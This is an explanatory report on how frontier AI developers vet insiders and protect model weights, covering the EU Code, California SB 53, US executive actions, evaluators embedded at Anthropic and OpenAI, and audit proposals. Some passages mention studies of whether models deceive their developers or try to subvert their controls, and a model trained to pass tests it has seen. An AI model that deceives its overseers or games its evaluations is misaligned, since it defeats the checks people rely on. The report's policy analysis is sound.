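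A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The justification goes into a report that is due by the model's release and may leave out only what national security law requires it to withhold. The public gets a summary at most. Staff may already have used the model for months by the time the report is due.

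CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere. Developers that do not sign must still obey the Act but can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

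The Commission still relies heavily on developers' own accounts of what they do. Access to a model lets officials see how it answers, but they would need personnel records to find out whether anyone had checked a contractor's references. They would also need enough staff to read those records. The experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### California's SB 53

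*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by "internal or external parties". They may not make materially false or misleading statements about following the framework.

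The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer breaks the law if it promises two-person approval and doesn't use it, but not by openly leaving sophisticated insiders out of scope, as Anthropic did in February. This gives companies a reason to promise little, but it also makes their promises more reliable.

The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

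However, the definition covers only certain incidents. It includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, whoever asks for it, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If an insider personally directed a restricted model through an attack on a power company, the attack would therefore probably not count, even though preventing such attacks is one of the main reasons for restricting these models.

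The rule on reporting theft has a similar gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a planted agent copied a model and sent it to whoever planted them, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to trace the harm to the theft. The EU Code requires developers to report a theft of weights within five days of becoming aware of it.

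SB 53's whistleblower rules may do more to expose weak vetting. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many security engineers. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They can also report a breach of the law, such as a developer skipping background checks that it promised in its framework.

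Large developers must offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so they may not help the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in a dispute over sensitive information. They would probably not cover a vendor's contractor who noticed missing filters either, because the developer does not employ him. California's general whistleblower law covers more workers.

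A large developer that does nothing faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group, and bad publicity would probably cost that company more.

### The June order and the September accord

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

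Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. Using the full 30 days could shorten a six-month head start for outside defenders by about a sixth.

The government's access comes with "insider-risk" requirements, as well as rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and use, but the order does not specify them. The insider-risk requirements matter because officials who test a model become insiders too, and Snowden and Teixeira both had government clearances when they leaked classified documents. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, though few of these organisations can run an insider-risk programme.

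A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, and the order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of models. But a developer may prefer to cooperate, since the Commerce Department's order on foreign nationals, also in June, showed that the government has other powers.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

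The controls Mascellino describes concern what models can do and whether they hack other systems. He mentions no requirement to vet staff or protect weights from theft. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding, and a signatory that does nothing would probably face embarrassment.

### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most visible change since the accord is that outside evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic said some safety evidence could help malicious actors or rivals, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

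The table compares three of these arrangements. Its details come from Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
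| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Training, evaluation and internal use of models, within agreed rules | OpenAI's internal tests of its models' alignment |
| Aim | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Find out whether models try to subvert their controls | Judge how well the tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

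Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. OpenAI's assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

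METR has already had to use a right of that kind. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, a much broader power than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's interpretation of it.

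OpenAI has been more restrictive about access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears to fall well short. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks the pilot may satisfy the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily and the assessors are credible.

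METR could probably look into vetting at Anthropic, because its remit includes the company's practices and incidents. Apollo Research and Transluce are at OpenAI to study models, so an evaluator who spends four months looking for deceptive models may learn almost nothing about how the company screens its contractors.

### Who vets the inspectors

Embedded evaluators are also insiders, and a spy might find it easier to join a small nonprofit than OpenAI. METR is an especially attractive target because it has agreements with both companies, so one coerced employee there might know secrets from two rivals.

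METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys and later probed its public-facing systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. A stolen key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be much more serious.

Under the EU Code, outside evaluators must have appropriate security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. The rule on background checks also applies to evaluators who could access the weights. The developer may not store or analyse an evaluator's test conversations without permission. This protects the tests, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them, but it also removes the record that would help expose an evaluator misusing the model. One solution would be to keep an encrypted copy of the conversations that nobody can open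 without approval from both the developer and the evaluator's organisation.

The background checks create another conflict, because if Anthropic alone decided which METR staff were safe to admit, it could turn away its sharpest critics. A government office or accreditation body could do the checks instead and tell the company only who had passed.

### Proposals for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest proposal. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its information security and internal use of models, and compare its practices with its own promises, the law and the industry's best practice. They would see confidential records and interview staff. They would give the company's board a full report and could publish a redacted one.

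One proposal for auditing AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for leading developers because it relies less on the company's own statements. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. For now, a developer that left a group of contractors out of its records might fool its auditor.

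Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a narrower method, in which evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. Apollo designed it for models that deceive their developers, but it would also suit a claim such as "no employee acting alone can copy the weights". Its weakness for insider security is that a developer can avoid failing by claiming less. Brundage and colleagues want a comparison with best practice, which would expose that omission.

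The EU Code also provides for outside security reviews, but mainly where the developer lacks its own expertise, so a large company could argue that it doesn't need one. When a review does take place, the company usually pays for it and may prefer a lenient reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid in other ways and supervised by an official body. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business from more auditing, though these people also know the most about how auditing works.

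An auditor can check whether a vetting system operates as the company describes it, but not whether everyone who passed is trustworthy.

| An auditor can find out | The auditor still won't know |
|---|---|
| Whether everyone who can reach the weights has had a background check | Whether someone with a clean record is a spy |
| Whether a vendor rejects applicants with false identities | Whether it would reject an agent who applies under his own name |
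| Whether copying the weights really takes two people | Whether those two are working together |
| Whether partners have stated that they screen their staff | How well they do it, unless the partners let the auditor in |

Auditors can easily find missing background checks by sampling files. If 5% of the people with access had no check, an auditor who read 60 files at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

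An auditor would learn more by sending test applicants, because this would measure how many impostors a vendor catches. Suppose an auditor sends 20 applicants with false identities and the vendor stops 16. The best estimate of the vendor's catch rate is 80%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The result would apply only to impostors like the ones the auditor sent.

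Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want continuous automated checks between the deeper reviews. An audit's scope matters as much as its frequency, since even daily tests of Anthropic's public service could have missed the gap on its contractors' platforms.
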